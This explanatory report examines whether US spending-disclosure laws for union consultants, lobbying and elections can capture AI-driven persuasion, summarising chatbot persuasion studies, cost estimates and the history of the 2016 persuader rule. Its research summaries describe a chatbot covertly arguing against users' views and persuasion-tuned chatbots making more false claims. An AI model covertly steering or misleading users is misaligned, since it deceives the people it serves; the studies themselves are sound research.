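# Mandatory disclosure of spending on AI-driven persuasion of workers, voters and users

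## What a spending report does and how it differs from a label

Spending disclosure laws require anyone who pays for persuasion to disclose the payment publicly. In the United States, such laws apply to consultants whom employers hire during union campaigns, to lobbyists, to agents of foreign governments and to election campaigns. The oldest of them, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, dates from 1938, when persuasion required either someone's working hours or paid space in print or on air. A conversational AI system needs neither to hold thousands of conversations a day, each tailored to the person, for very little money, and it is unclear whether laws based on payments can track it.

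For example, the hospital company Prime Healthcare hired a firm, East Coast Labor Relations, at $3,800 a day before a union election in Maine, according to *$3,800 a Day at Prime Healthcare, Plus Two More Late Filings* (2026), a roundup by LaborLab, an advocacy group that tracks such contracts and campaigns against them. The rate is public because the firm had to file Form LM-20. Under the Department of Labor's *Instructions for Form LM-20*, the consultant must name the employer, date the agreement, explain its terms and attach any written contract. The form also has fields for the months of the work, the people who will do it, and the workers and union concerned. The Department estimates that the form takes about half an hour to fill in.

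Suppose a hospital adds a chatbot to the app in which nurses check their shifts. A nurse asks what union dues would cost and whether strikers can lose their jobs, and the chatbot answers along lines that management has approved. This example is invented, but employers do send anti-union messages through workplace technology. Reiber and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, studied union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University and listed such messaging among the employers' recurring tactics. *Who's Got the Power?* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), a paper from two advocacy groups, uses the term "digital captive audience" for workers who must open an app to clock in. *Belaboring the Algorithm* describes unions using the technology too, by encouraging workers to ask chatbots about workplace policies.

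The public record might show nothing about the hospital's chatbot. If the hospital's own staff built it, their pay is exempt under the U.S. Code's *Report of employers*, and the other costs of the employer's own messages are reportable only if the purpose is to coerce workers or to gather information about them in a labour dispute. If an outside company supplied it, reporting depends largely on whether that company counts as a persuader or only a technician. The Department of Labor's interpretative manual describes an employer who commissioned anti-union cartoons and ran them in newspapers under the employer's own name. Neither the employer nor the artist had to report, since the artist's work was "only a technical step" in getting the employer's message out. A chatbot vendor could argue the same, but the analogy is shaky because the employer could review the cartoons before printing them,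 whereas a chatbot sends workers replies the employer hasn't seen.

A nurse might also ask a general-purpose chatbot with no connection to the hospital. *AI Search*, by Brunswick Group, a consultancy that sells this kind of advice, warns employers that a worker's first message about a union may come from a chatbot, and recommends writing every statement and FAQ with AI systems in mind. An employer who follows that advice pays to influence the chatbot's answers without addressing workers directly.

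### The terms

East Coast Labor Relations filed a spending report, a legally required filing that states who paid whom, how much and for what persuasion. A disclaimer appears with the message itself and tells the audience who paid for it or that an AI system produced it, but usually gives no amount. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, proposed an on-air disclaimer stating that a political advertisement contained information "generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence". The privacy group EPIC complained in its *Comment on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) that the wording would treat an AI-written jingle and a faked video of a candidate alike. The announcement also did not include the payer or the price. Viewers who want to know the price of the airtime have to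 check the political file, a public record that broadcasters must keep.

An ad archive is a public, searchable store of advertisements with data on who paid for them, how much they paid and who saw them. It shows both the message and the spending, which a spending report seldom does. Form LM-20, for example, gives the terms of a consultant's agreement but not what the consultant told the workers.

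The sponsor is the person or organisation that pays for the persuasion and on whose behalf it is done. In both hospital cases the sponsor is the hospital, whoever or whatever delivers the message. A trigger is the fact that creates a duty to report, such as a contract, a payment above a set sum or direct contact with the audience. A reporting threshold is the amount of money or working time below which no report is due. Under US lobbying law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20*, people who spend less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying over three months do not count as lobbyists. The statute on union consultants sets no minimum, so even a single day's work may have to be reported.

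### From a payment to a consequence

Six things have to happen before a spending report can affect anyone. The labour disclosure regime, which has run since 1959, shows how each can fail.

1. The law has to define the activity. The labour statute covers anyone who arranges with an employer to persuade employees, "directly or indirectly", about organising. Lobbying law covers communication with listed officials, and the Congressional Research Service describes grassroots lobbying, where a sponsor rouses the public to press those officials, as generally unregulated.

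2. A trigger has to apply. The usual one for union consultants, according to the Department of Labor's web page on employer and consultant reports, is direct contact with employees. A consultant who only writes material for managers to use normally falls under an exemption for "advice". Frerick and colleagues place most consultants inside that exemption, and cite the Department's estimate from 2016 that a narrower reading would bring in about ten times as many consultant reports.

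3. Someone has to file. The duty falls on people who often have reason to keep quiet, and the government may not know that a contract exists. The Department of Labor's *Persuader Reporting Tip Line* asks members of the public to name employers and consultants who should be filing and are not. LaborLab's *Still One-Sided* (2026) puts the latest fall in employers' compliance at the steepest in four years of tracking, though LaborLab is an interested party.

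4. The filing has to be accurate and on time. Form LM-20 is due within 30 days of the agreement. In one batch of five that LaborLab's *Union-Busters Keep Waiting Until the Vote Is Over to Disclose* (2026) examined, four appeared after the count. Some of those may have been perfectly lawful, since a firm that signs three weeks before a vote can file after it and still meet the deadline. The employer's own report is due 90 days after its financial year ends, so a payment made early in the year can stay off the record for almost 15 months.

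5. The government has to publish the filing in a form people can use. The Department posts reports online, where anyone can search by employer or consultant. That helps a worker who knows the forms exist. LaborLab's contribution is largely to match each filing with the result of the election it concerned. Even then a daily rate means little without the number of days.

6. Somebody has to act on it. A worker may discount what the consultant says, a journalist may write about the bill, or an official may go after those who did not file. The Department of Labor's manual sets out the official remedies: civil suits, and up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful violations. Frerick and colleagues blame weak compliance on the lack of financial penalties and on lacklustre enforcement.

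Losses at each step compound. If four-fifths of the relevant spending got through each step, only about a quarter would get through all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). This example is not an estimate for any real law, but it illustrates how disclosure rules can look sound at every step and still give the public little information. The same six steps apply to the lobbying, election and platform rules discussed below, and to any new rule for AI.

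### What disclosure is for

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld campaign finance reporting requirements for three reasons that lawyers still use. Disclosure informs the audience about where the money comes from, deters conduct that people would not want made public, and gives enforcers records they can use to detect violations of other rules. In practice, each of these aims requires something different from a report.

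A spending report can inform people's decisions only if it arrives before they make them. The Department of Labor reasons that workers can better weigh the arguments of an anti-union campaign if they know an outsider is managing it. A report that appears after the vote is useless for that purpose. It is also somewhat unclear what the audience should learn. *Disclosure's Last Stand?*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, observes that courts have defined this "informational interest" very broadly. Such a broad aim is easy to defend in court, but it makes it hard to judge whether a given report has succeeded.

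A spending report can deter the sponsor even if nobody reads it. The Senate's McClellan Committee, whose hearings in the late 1950s led to the labour statute, heard about consultants who had planted their own employees inside unions to learn the unions' plans. An employer who expects such an arrangement to be made public may decide against it. But many employers are happy to defend an anti-union campaign in public, and disclosure will not deter them.

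When enforcers use spending reports as evidence, detail matters more than speed. Filers under the labour statute must keep supporting records for at least five years, and a late report with the contract attached can still help an investigator. But such evidence is most useful where there is a limit to enforce, as there is on campaign contributions, and persuading workers is mostly legal. The Department of Labor's instructions state that the duty to report an activity has no bearing on whether it is lawful. If AI persuasion breaks no other rule, investigators will mainly find violations of the record-keeping requirement itself.

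A disclaimer informs people more directly than a report does because it appears with the message, though whether it changes anyone's mind is a question for experiments. It is much less useful to enforcers. For example, they would learn nothing about the contract behind an answer in the nurse's app from a notice that an AI system wrote it.

Legislators have often settled for disclosure because stronger measures conflict with the right to speak. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court struck down ceilings on campaign spending but upheld the reporting rules. Disclosure is the only kind of campaign finance rule that courts have consistently approved, according to *Disclosure's Last Stand?*. The Congressional Research Service traces the same preference in lobbying law to the constitutional right to petition the government, since registration, unlike a ban, leaves everyone free to lobby. Disclosure is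 also practical because officials can check a filing without deciding whether the argument behind it was true or fair. But disclosure still burdens speech and association, and critics have contested it in court since *Buckley*.

### Workers, voters and users

The legal duty depends on whom the sponsor is trying to persuade, and about what. The Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959 covers efforts to persuade workers about unions and, on paper at least, applies to both sides. The Department of Labor's *Persuader Rule Fact Sheet* (2016) describes parallel reports in which unions disclose their finances, including what they spend on organising, and employers disclose the consultants they hire. Election law covers efforts to persuade voters. The First Amendment Encyclopedia summarises the provision at issue in *Buckley*, under which people and groups who expressly advocate a candidate's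 election or defeat report their money to the Federal Election Commission. Lobbyists and foreign agents register under other laws, which use different definitions and require filing with different offices.

Companies that try to persuade people to buy things file almost no spending reports of this kind. Consumer law forbids deception and often requires a disclaimer identifying an advertisement as such, but it does not generally make a company report how much it spent on persuading its customers or whom it paid to do it. There are narrow exceptions, such as the US rule that drug makers report their payments to doctors.

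These divisions made more sense when each kind of persuasion had its own specialists and channels. A single AI system could talk to a nurse in one day about a union vote, a ballot measure on hospital staffing and a brand of running shoes. The first conversation might fall under labour law, the second under a state's election law, and the third under no reporting rule.

All of the reporting regimes are based on the assumption that spending roughly indicates how much persuasion took place. This holds for a human consultant. If one charges $3,800 for an eight-hour day of twenty-minute talks, each conversation costs about $158, and a reader who knows the total bill can estimate how many there could have been. With a chatbot on a flat licence fee, the bill may be the same for ten conversations or ten thousand. A threshold in dollars or working hours could then exempt a very large chatbot campaign,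 while a small firm that sends one consultant to one meeting has to file.

Payments still matter, because it is useful to know who paid, and through whom, even when the sum is trivial. A defender of the present laws can also fairly reply that sponsors still spend money on data, staff and getting people's attention, so a serious campaign will generate bills somewhere. How far that reply holds depends on whether money is still a good measure of persuasion when AI does the persuading.

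## How well AI persuades and what it costs

How much readers can learn from a spending report depends on how much persuasion a given sum buys. Researchers have measured chatbots' persuasiveness fairly well. They typically recruit people online, ask them to rate a candidate or a policy, randomly assign some of them to talk with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then ask again. The effect is usually the difference from a comparison group, in points on a 100-point scale or in percentage points. Chatbots do well on this measure, but it is much less clear what a sponsor must spend to get people into the conversation.

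### Voters and policy issues

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,306 Americans two months before the 2024 US presidential election. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers compared the two groups with each other and with their own earlier answers, because nobody had a neutral conversation. In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University article by Waldron (2026). The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In similar experiments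 with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect came from facts, though not in every case. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. Under this restriction, the chatbot for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 2.5 points, compared with 7.2 without it. The same restriction made no measurable difference to vote intentions for his Liberal rival, Mark Carney.

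The US figures come from people who were not warned which side the chatbot was on. In their methods section, the researchers report telling the Americans that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and revealing its instructions afterwards. A press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes the participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, but the methods section is the better evidence.

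*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote.

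The researchers also looked for what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added an estimated 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the user added only 0.4, which is surprisingly little given public worry about tailored messages. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Later training mattered even more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. In another test, a second model scored at least a dozen draft replies at each turn and sent the most promising one. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model from 2024. The amount a sponsor spends on computing is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive its chatbot is.

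The same methods tended to make the chatbots less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. With the combination of methods they estimated to be most persuasive, chatbots moved opinion by 15.9 points and got nearly 30% of their claims wrong, compared with 16% on average. One model explicitly told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. More likely, a chatbot pushed to make more and more claims starts to run out of true ones. A spending report would not show how persuasive or accurate a chatbot was.

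### Champions, canvassers and petitions

Human persuaders are the natural benchmark for AI because existing disclosure laws were written with them in mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuaders. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

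The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. After eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Most of the advantage seems to come from the volume of information. The contest also took place entirely in text between strangers, which suits a language model, and a canvasser speaking to people in person might have done better.

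AI is also far cheaper. A ten-minute conversation costs about £23 in pay at the canvassers' generous rate of £140 an hour, compared with a few pence for the AI.

Most of these results measure stated opinions, which don't reliably predict behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour by asking 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Across versions of the chatbot, the effect on opinions was uncorrelated with the effect on signing. Arguing with information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

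The explanation may be that the chatbots had two separate effects. They changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but gained extra signatures mainly from people who did. A chatbot that changes few minds could therefore still be very useful to a sponsor who wants turnout, donations or signatures. Signing a petition takes little effort, though, so these results give little reason to expect similar effects on a vote or a strike. The contest with canvassers did measure donations. Participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, and AI raised the average gift to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

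### Paid participants and fading effects

The effects shrink considerably with time. In the large UK study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimated that slightly more than a third remained after a similar period, or about a quarter on the cautious assumption that everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their old view. In the contest between AI and human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

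A sponsor who knows this has good reason to persuade people late. A conversation in the week before an election or union vote probably keeps most of its effect until the ballot, and spending in that week is also the least likely to reach the public record in time.

A larger doubt is whether people would start these conversations outside an experiment. In nearly all these studies, researchers paid people to take part. Participants in the large UK study averaged seven exchanges, although they could stop after two and still collect their fee, so they can't have found it too tedious. But they had signed up for a survey and set the time aside, while someone at home with a phone has other things to do.

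Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people, recruited from registered voters in three US states, use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they randomly assigned the participants to three groups. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. The second group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject. The third group received no persuasion.

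Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. A broader three-question index showed a small real effect. The one open conversation moved support for the basic income by 21 points.

The covert chatbot failed largely because it rarely had a chance to argue. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention a basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60%. Even so, the subject came up in only 3.4% of conversations. When it did, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users who had more of these exchanges were no more persuaded than users who had fewer, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Passing remarks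 also seem to be much less persuasive than a real argument.

Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would risk losing more of them.

This is probably the best available evidence on covert persuasion by the company that runs a chatbot, but it covers only one topic and a deliberately restrained instruction. The researchers did not train the model to persuade, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which if anything gave the chatbot more openings than usual. It is weaker evidence about a campaign that openly invites people to talk, or an employer whose staff are already asking about the union. In those cases the subject comes up by design, so the 21-point result is arguably more relevant, though such effects usually fade.

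### The price of a persuaded voter

A conversation has a generation cost, which is the cost of producing the message or conversation, and a reach cost, which is the cost of getting a person to receive it or take part. The two are hard to separate for a human canvasser, because the same hour's wage pays for finding people and talking to them. AI nearly eliminates the generation cost but leaves the reach cost roughly unchanged.

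Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated both. In two survey experiments with about 10,400 people, chatbots were roughly as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still up by about 5 after five weeks. The researchers then went looking for people willing to talk, in three ways:

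- They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, and got 55 conversations. With about $0.05 each for running the model, a conversation cost $3.68.
- They offered $1 for taking part, again through Meta, which brought the cost down to $2.64.
- They priced recruitment through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, at $2.39 per conversation, including participants' pay and the site's fees.

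If each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, it takes 20 conversations to gain one supporter. The cost per persuaded voter is then $74, $53 and $48 respectively. Generation accounts for only 1% to 2% of that cost.

The $100 comparison figure for traditional methods is much less reliable than it looks. Chen and colleagues based it on unskippable YouTube advertisements at $50 per thousand views, a price that campaign professionals gave them, although Google's own data suggested $2.70 to $8.10. They also had to guess how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey carries over to real life, where people look away. The 12 academics and campaign practitioners they asked gave a median answer of 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%. For the chatbot, they assumed that the full effect carries over.

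With those inputs, the cost of a voter persuaded by advertising is $1 divided by the share of the survey effect that survives. At 1% it is $100, and at the experts' median of 14% it is about $7, far less than for any of the chatbots. Advertising is cheaper than all of them if it keeps more than about 2% of its survey effect. The researchers acknowledge both assumptions and say they may be overstating the chatbot's effect, since the people they found through Meta seemed less engaged than those on Prolific. The range of $48 to $74 is a reasonable first estimate of what a chatbot campaign costs under favourable conditions, but it is not good evidence that chatbots are cheaper than advertisements.

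The researchers also judge that traditional methods scale more easily. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 extra votes if all of them took part. Of the 8,253 people on Meta who saw the advertisement offering payment, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing that advertisement to 130 million American adults might yield 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million viewers and gain about 21,000 votes. The two methods gain about the same number of votes per person shown an advertisement, so the case for the traditional approach depends mostly on how easily a campaign can buy that many views. Chatbots might catch up if people get used to discussing politics with them.

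### A worked example

Suppose a campaign runs a chatbot that argues for a candidate, and ask how many conversations it could hold before its spending became reportable. The assumptions are these:

- The conversation has six exchanges, and the chatbot writes 294 words each time, as in the contest with the debaters.
- The user writes about 22 words each time, as in the second of the two survey experiments by Chen and colleagues.
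- Models charge by the token, a chunk of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. A reply is then about 400 tokens and a user's message about 30.
- The campaign's instructions to the chatbot take up 1,000 tokens. The model rereads these instructions and the whole conversation so far before every reply, at full price.
- The price is $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. This was Anthropic's list price in 2025 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in that same experiment.

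Over six exchanges, the model reads about 12,600 tokens for 3.8 cents and writes 2,400 for 3.6 cents. Generating the conversation therefore costs about 7.4 cents, slightly more than the 5 cents Chen and colleagues paid for shorter ones.

The example uses reporting thresholds from US federal election law. A person or group other than a political committee generally has to report independent spending for or against a candidate once it exceeds $250 in a year. Reports are due sooner once spending reaches $1,000 shortly before an election, or $10,000 earlier on. The example assumes, without settling the question, that a chatbot conversation counts as such spending. The two columns on the right add the cost of reaching people through Meta advertising without payment and through Prolific.

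| Reporting threshold | Conversations, generation cost only | With Meta advertising | With Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | about 3,400 | about 67 | about 100 |
| $1,000 | about 13,500 | about 270 | about 410 |
| $10,000 | about 135,000 | about 2,700 | about 4,100 |

If a campaign paid only to generate the conversations, it could hold about 3,400 of them before it had to file its first report. At the optimistic rate of one supporter per 20 conversations, it would win over about 170 people. If it also had to recruit people through Meta, it would reach the reporting threshold after 67 conversations, with about three supporters gained.

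If the model cost a tenth of the assumed price, every figure in the left-hand column would be ten times higher. The other two columns would barely change, because generation makes up only 2% to 3% of their total cost. Further cuts in AI prices would therefore make it much easier for a campaign that already has an audience to stay under a threshold, but would do little for one that buys its audience.

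Developing the chatbot costs money too. The 2025 UK study used 56,283 conversations to train the model that scored draft replies. At the Prolific rate above, collecting that many would cost about $135,000, well over any of these thresholds. But a sponsor could describe that spending as research, and may not need the training at all, since telling a model to use facts and evidence is free and the training added less than a point, on average, to the commercial models' persuasiveness.

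### What remains visible

A spending report can still capture the cost of reaching people when the sponsor buys its audience from someone else. Advertising, survey-site fees and payments to participants all produce records, and these costs grow roughly in line with the number of conversations. For a campaign that starts with no audience, spending therefore remains a tolerable measure of how much persuasion took place.

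Several election laws cover online messages only where there is a placement cost, the price of presenting a message to people on someone else's property or channel. Meta's charge for the advertisements is clearly a placement cost. The $1 that a participant receives for chatting is a reach cost but probably not a placement cost, so a campaign that paid people directly could spend heavily without being covered by these laws.

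Spending no longer reflects the amount of persuasion when the sponsor already has the audience. The hospital with the shift app pays nothing extra to reach its nurses, and neither does a union with an app for its members. At 7.4 cents per conversation, one conversation with each of 2,000 nurses would cost the hospital $148. A company that runs a popular chatbot need not pay anyone, since the covert campaign that Velez and colleagues tested consisted of a change to the chatbot's instructions. They suggest that outsiders could detect such campaigns by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and checking whether the answers change.

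## Employers' reports on anti-union consultants

Most employers who face a union campaign still hire consultants, and section 203 of the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959 requires reports on that spending. A hospital that uses its own app to argue with its nurses about unionizing may spend too little to appear in these reports. The section's history is useful for designing a rule for AI, because the law's two main problems, a broad exemption and weak enforcement, have nothing to do with technology.

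### Three forms

Employers and consultants report separately to the Office of Labor-Management Standards, the part of the Department of Labor that runs the reporting system and publishes the forms.

| Form | Who files | When it is due | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | Employer | 90 days after the employer's financial year ends | The date and amount of each payment, and the terms of the agreement |
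| LM-20 | Consultant | 30 days after the agreement | The employer's name and the terms of the agreement, but no total cost |
| LM-21 | Consultant | 90 days after the consultant's financial year ends | Money received from employers for labour relations "advice or services", and what the consultant spent |

The HR Policy Association, a group for corporate personnel executives, explains that employers must also state on Form LM-10 whether they are federal contractors. Contractors may not use federal money to pay persuaders.

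Workers often vote before the reports are due. Suppose that on March 1 a union asks the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that runs union elections, to hold a vote. The median wait was 38 days in the Department's figures in the Federal Register (2018), so the workers vote on April 8. A consultant who signed a contract on March 5 has to report by April 4, four days before the vote, but one who signed on March 15 has until April 14, six days after it. If the employer and the consultants all use the calendar year as their financial year, the forms that show total payments are not due until the end of the following March.

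Workers therefore have some chance of seeing Form LM-20 before they vote. But Shaw and Dobbs-Allsopp, of the advocacy group Governing for Impact, point out that the form does not require an estimate of what the campaign will cost. Workers can learn a daily rate if the contract states one, as Prime Healthcare's did.

Form LM-21 should be the most revealing of the three forms because it could show work that the other two leave out. A consultant who did any reportable persuasion during the year must also list receipts for "advice". But according to the Federal Register, one federal appeals court ruled in 1985 that a consultant need not list clients who received only advice, while two others had read the law more broadly.

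In practice the Department of Labor does not ask for most of this information. In April 2016 it stopped enforcing much of the section on receipts and spending. Shaw and Dobbs-Allsopp describe the policy as a temporary measure to ease the introduction of a new rule, but it stayed in place for years after that rule ended. Under the revised policy, *Special Enforcement Policy for Certain Form LM-21 Requirements* (2024), the department still accepts shortened entries as complete and excuses consultants from keeping records of what they leave out.

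### Where advice ends

The advice exemption in section 203(c) means nobody has to report "giving or agreeing to give advice" to an employer. The long-running dispute is over whether writing a speech for an executive to deliver counts as advice.

The Department of Labor has changed its interpretation of the "advice" exemption several times. In 1960 it treated writing a speech for an employer as reportable, and it told lawyers who asked that revising an employer's draft was reportable too. In 1962 it exempted any material that the employer was free to accept or reject. By the early 1980s it required no report unless the consultant had direct contact with workers, according to its *Interpretation of the "Advice" Exemption in Section 203(c)* (2016). In 2018 the Department instead described the 1962 interpretation as lasting for decades, with direct contact as the usual way to lose the exemption.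 Under either version, a consultant could write every leaflet and every supervisor's script without filing anything. The Department adopted an interpretation that required more reporting in January 2001, but a new administration withdrew it that April.

Martin Jay Levitt, a former consultant, described how this worked in a 1993 memoir that the 2016 rule quotes at length. He picked a few willing supervisors, who recruited loyal workers to lobby their colleagues, spread rumours and report on union meetings. Levitt rarely knew who these workers were, so nobody could connect him to them, and he never filed a report. His account may be as much about evasion as about the exemption, since the Department has long held that a consultant who reaches workers through an agent must report.

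The Department proposed a narrower exemption in 2011, received about 9,000 comments, and issued the final rule in March 2016. It defined advice as a recommendation about a decision or course of conduct. Consultants and employers would have had to report four kinds of work behind the scenes if one of its aims was to persuade workers:

- planning or directing what supervisors say and do
- writing, revising or choosing material for the employer to give to workers
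- running seminars at which the consultant helps employers develop anti-union tactics
- designing personnel policies, such as a bonus equal to the first month's union dues that the employer pays during a campaign.

Lawyers who only checked whether a letter was lawful would still not have had to report. Companies that sold stock videos or leaflets without helping the employer choose them would also have been exempt, and that exemption might also have covered a ready-made chatbot.

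The rule never took effect, and nobody filed a report under it. It was to apply to agreements from July 1, 2016, but a federal court in Texas blocked it nationwide on June 27 and made the order permanent in November. A court in Minnesota had also found that the rule probably conflicted with the statute in some of its uses, but declined to block it. The Department appealed the Texas ruling, changed its position under the next administration, and rescinded the rule in July 2018.

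### How many reports the rule would have added

The Department estimated the rule's effect in 2016, and made a very different estimate when it rescinded the rule two years later.

| Reports per year | Before the rule | With the rule (2016 estimate) | With the rule (2018 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form LM-20 (consultants) | 387 | 4,194 | 14,714 |
| Form LM-10 (employers) | 957 | 2,777 | 13,297 |

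The claim that the rule would have brought in about ten times as many consultant reports comes from the 2016 figures. Nearly half of those reports, 2,090, would have been for seminars. The Department of Labor assumed that 1,045 trade associations would each sponsor one seminar a year and that consultants would hold another 1,045 on their own.

The other 2,104 reports came from union campaigns. The Department took an average of about 2,700 requests for union elections a year and assumed that employers hired a consultant in 78% of them, the mean of several studies. Its starting figure of 387 reports, taken from an earlier paperwork estimate, was low. Consultants had actually filed about 545 a year between 2010 and 2014. Compared with those filings, the rule would have produced roughly four times as many reports for union campaigns alone, rather than ten.

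The 2018 estimate is weaker. The Department assumed, without data, that for every agreement connected with an election there would be five that were not. It relied on a comment from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the rule, which predicted that the "vast majority" of reportable work would happen outside election campaigns.

The estimated cost changed just as much. In 2017 the Department expected that rescinding the rule would save about $1.2 million a year. By the following summer it had raised that estimate to $92.9 million, now assuming that an LM-20 would take 15 hours to complete instead of 98 minutes, and that about 224,000 employers and firms with nothing to report would each spend 2.75 hours confirming that. The Texas judge had cited a think tank's estimate of $7.5 billion to $10.6 billion for the first year alone, which the Department did not adopt even when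 it rescinded the rule.

### The lawyers' case and the Department's reply

Lawyers were mainly concerned about confidentiality. The American Bar Association argued that a lawyer who filed would have to reveal who the client was, that the client had sought help, and what the lawyer had done. Employers might then avoid seeking legal advice they needed. The Texas judge heard evidence that some law firms were already planning to stop doing work that would require a report. Opponents also pointed out that unions can withhold the details of some payments to lawyers if disclosure would expose their organising strategy.

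The Department answered in 2016 that the rule applied to lawyers only when they did the same campaign work as other consultants. A separate section of the Act protects what clients tell their lawyers, and the bar's ethics rules allow disclosures that the law requires. Congress had also considered an exemption for lawyers in 1959 and dropped it. These are good answers to the claim that the rule violated legal privilege, which covers communications between lawyer and client, but weaker answers to concerns about the wider duty of confidentiality. According to the Federal Register, even 27 law professors who supported the rule did not dispute that it would require the disclosure of some information that lawyers normally keep private.

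The confidentiality objection seems strongest for a law firm that gives legal advice and runs the campaign under one contract, because a report would show when the employer became worried enough to call the firm. It is much weaker for someone who only writes leaflets. Lawyers who meet workers directly must already disclose the arrangement despite confidentiality, and the bar did not ask the Department to change that.

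Employers also argued from the wording of the statute that a draft speech is a recommendation, because the employer can throw it away. The Department adopted this view in 2018 and compared it to a 2011 Supreme Court case in which an investment adviser had helped prepare a fund's prospectuses. The Court held that the fund had made the statements in them, since it had the final say. Supporters of the 2016 rule replied that the Act covers persuasion "directly or indirectly", and that writing a campaign for someone else to deliver is the obvious example of indirect persuasion. In 2018 the Department interpreted "indirectly" to mean sending an agent to talk to workers. Both readings are possible, but the history favours the supporters' reading, because the hearings that led to the Act dealt at length with Nathan Shefferman, a consultant who preferred to work out of sight.

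The complaint that the rule was vague is harder to dismiss. Under the 2016 rule, a lawyer who edited a manager's letter had to report if one purpose was to make it more persuasive, but not if the only purpose was to make it lawful. Replacing an illegal threat with a polite argument can make a letter both lawful and more persuasive. Similarly, a consultant's suggestion of a longer lunch break could be reportable or not depending on why the consultant made it, so an investigator would have had to look into motives.

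The Department replied to the free speech objection that the rule did not limit what employers could say, when, or how. The Texas court nevertheless thought the challengers were likely to win on both constitutional grounds and the wording of the Act.

The two sides also disagreed about what workers would gain. The Department argued in 2016 that workers who are told a union is an outside "third party" may take the argument differently once they know that outsiders wrote it. They may also be less convinced that there is no money for raises if they know their employer is paying a large consulting bill. In 2018 the Department countered that workers already know the message is their employer's, so the ghostwriter's name tells them little. It considered it more useful for workers to learn that an apparently independent visitor is paid by the employer. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't address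 the size of the bill, which would be new information to workers whoever delivered the speech.

### Who files, and when

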